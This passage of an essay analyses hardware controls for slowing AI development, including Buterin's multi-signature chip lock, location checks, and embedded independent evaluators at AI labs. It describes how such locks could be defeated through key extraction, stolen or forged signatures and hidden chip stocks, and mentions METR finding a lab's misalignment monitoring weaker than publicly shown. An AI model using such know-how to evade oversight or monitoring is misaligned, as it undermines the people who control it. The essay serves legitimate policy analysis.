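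Buterin opposed Verdon's case for maximum speed, saying that a four-year delay to human-level AI would be worthwhile but a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. According to Coinlive, he argued that more computing power can't speed up approaches that properly involve people and respect their circumstances. He pointed out that some Americans build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless, and called this "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

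Homelessness is a slightly odd example, because delaying AI wouldn't house anyone. The point about pace is better, because court cases and elections take about as long as they did before AI, so institutions fall further behind when the technology speeds up. Verdon can reply that every year of delay harms people who are ill or poor. Buterin largely agrees, so he rejects a very long delay.

Buterin also doubted that humanity could choose an eight-year path over a four-year one. A soft pause would be one way to do so, but it would add only one to two years, at most half of the four extra years he wants. Verdon has a business interest in the answer, since his company designs a new kind of AI chip. New designs are also a problem for the lock, because a rule written for Nvidia's processors might not cover a chip that works on different principles.

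The public seems closer to Buterin than to Verdon. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. This is much better evidence than Buterin's nine polls of his own followers. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not agree to lose most of it for a year. The first of the main criticisms of a global pause that Zvi Mowshowitz listed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* was that America would never do it.

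### Other locks on chips

Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several other hardware controls. The simplest only checks where a chip is. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export.

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question, and the chip uses a secret key that only it has to answer. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way. Light travels about 400 kilometres through glass fibre in that time, so the chip can't be further away than that. The owner can make the chip seem more distant by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind for customers who wanted it.

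Sastry and colleagues list multiparty approval of training runs among their stronger measures. As in Buterin's scheme, no single party can act alone, but the approvers judge each run separately. They could stop one reckless project and leave hospitals running, which a soft pause can't do, but they could also agree to block a competitor. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues found that some compute policies were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research.

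In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip, monitor it and enforce agreed rules, with both inside a case that detects tampering. The system could, for example, cap the size of a training run or prove, without revealing the model, that a developer had run a safety test. The design would be open source so that rival countries could check it for hidden functions.

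Its rules could also change after the chip was sold, which is useful because fixed rules go out of date. But anyone who could change the rules could turn a general limit into a ban on one company. The update procedure would therefore need at least as much protection as Buterin's weekly signature.

| Design | What it controls | Could someone use it selectively? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Nothing directly; it shows roughly where a chip is | Yes, to find particular buyers | Software exists |
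| Multiparty approval | One training run at a time | Yes, if enough approvers agree | Research |
| Flexible guarantees | Whatever the installed rules cover | Depends on the rules and who can change them | Design and early engineering |
| Soft pause | All locked chips at once | No, if every chip has the same lock | Signatures are routine, but a lock that resists its owner is not |

The more neutral designs are further from being ready, and few people are working on them. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) described a small group of engineers developing the technology that a slowdown would need.

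Buterin's newest proposal is a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights across jurisdictions, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*. No single organization would hold the whole model, and a thief would have to steal from every site to get it. But if half the model ran in Canada and half in Singapore, each token (a word or part of one) would need a round trip of about a fifth of a second, limiting an answer to about five tokens a second. Either country could also stop the model by withdrawing its part.

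### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia opposes chip locks that anyone other than the owner controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He called a built-in kill switch a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a gift to hackers. He argued that chip buyers would have no choice about it, whereas phone owners can choose whether to turn on remote wiping.

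Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, which the American government promoted in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. A year later the researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep their encryption while avoiding the government's access, and the project soon collapsed. The example therefore warns as much about owners defeating a lock as about hackers abusing it.

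Nvidia had a commercial reason to object, though that doesn't make Reber wrong. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, and a lock under American control would have driven away customers in China. Reber's argument is strong against a secret switch or one that a single government controls, but weaker against Buterin's lock, which would be public and have no command for turning off one customer.

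A hacker could still halt the world's AI under the three-signature rule by destroying just one body's key or keeping its staff from using it for a week. Backup keys would reduce this risk but would give thieves more to steal. Restarting the chips afterwards could also be slow, as it was for Amazon's servers in 2025.

During a real halt, owners would want to keep their chips running, and they would have physical possession and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected area of Intel server processors. Hands-on attacks are hard to scale. If unlocking a chip took ten hours, unlocking the 43,000 needed for a large training run would take one person about 215 years, or a staff of 400 a little over six months.

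A stolen signing key would be far worse, because it would work on every chip at once. In 2010 hackers were able to work out the key Sony used to approve PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random. Anyone could then sign programs that every console would accept. A thief would need all three keys to defeat Buterin's brake, but only two under the looser rule, so the rule that prevents most wrongful halts also makes the brake easier to defeat with stolen keys.

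The signatures may become forgeable while the chips are still in use. In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expects AI to crack more things that people assumed were safe. Anyone who learned to forge the signatures could keep their chips running through a halt. Manufacturers would need a way to replace the signature method in chips they had already sold, which would create another route for tampering.

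### Old chips and absent countries

None of today's chips has Buterin's lock. Even if every new chip had one from tomorrow, and the computing power sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would still supply about 40% of the world's AI compute after one year and 16% after two. The brake could cut compute by 90% after about two and a half years and by 99% after five. Owners would retire some old chips, which would shorten the wait slightly, but designing and testing the lock would add to it.

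That schedule is a serious weakness if the shortest forecasts are right and AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027. Governments could cover the gap by registering existing chips and cutting power to large data centers in an emergency. They could start now, since the sites are few and easy to see. But officials would decide which sites to switch off, and Buterin wants to remove that kind of choice.

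Countries may also refuse to join. If Nvidia's chips had the lock and Huawei's didn't, a halt would stop about 96% of the computing power that the two companies are producing in 2026, which is well within Buterin's range. But China would then have most of the computing power still running. An American president would be very unlikely to accept that, so the scheme has almost no political chance without China, even though it looks technically adequate.

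China has reasons to refuse too. It has been subject to American chip controls for four years, and it would have to trust that a chip designed in California has no hidden functions. Open designs and joint inspections could help, and each country could make its own chips to the same published standard. The United States would then have to trust inspections inside Chinese factories. Each government would be tempted to keep a secret stock of unlocked chips, because even a small stock would be far more valuable than usual during a halt.

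### Inspectors who cannot forbid

Someone also has to notice when to use the brake. Many warning signs would appear first inside AI companies, whose managers have strong reasons to think everything is fine. In autumn 2026, two leading companies let outsiders in to look for such signs.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from the evaluation group METR had received access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups with similar roles: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Mowshowitz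 calls them "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195* (2026).

These inspectors are trusted intermediaries but not gatekeepers, because none of them can stop a release or favour one company's model over another's. There is therefore much less reason to capture them, and much less harm if someone does. They could still mislead the public by missing a problem, and since METR works in both companies, it could make the same mistake at both.

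Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The examiners' agencies have legal authority to order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR has an agreement that the company could decline to renew. Access also doesn't guarantee success. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when a group of its London traders lost about $6 billion.

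METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published the same month, shows why access matters. METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and it found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learned of METR's lower opinion but couldn't examine the reasons for it.

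Some redactions are unavoidable, because a detailed account of weak monitoring would help people evade it. Delays are harder to justify in an emergency. If OpenAI asked to delay an alarming report by a month, Buterin's three bodies might sign four more times before reading it. An agreement that let inspectors warn the signers privately would solve this without publishing secrets, but it would also give the inspectors some influence over whether the world's chips keep running.
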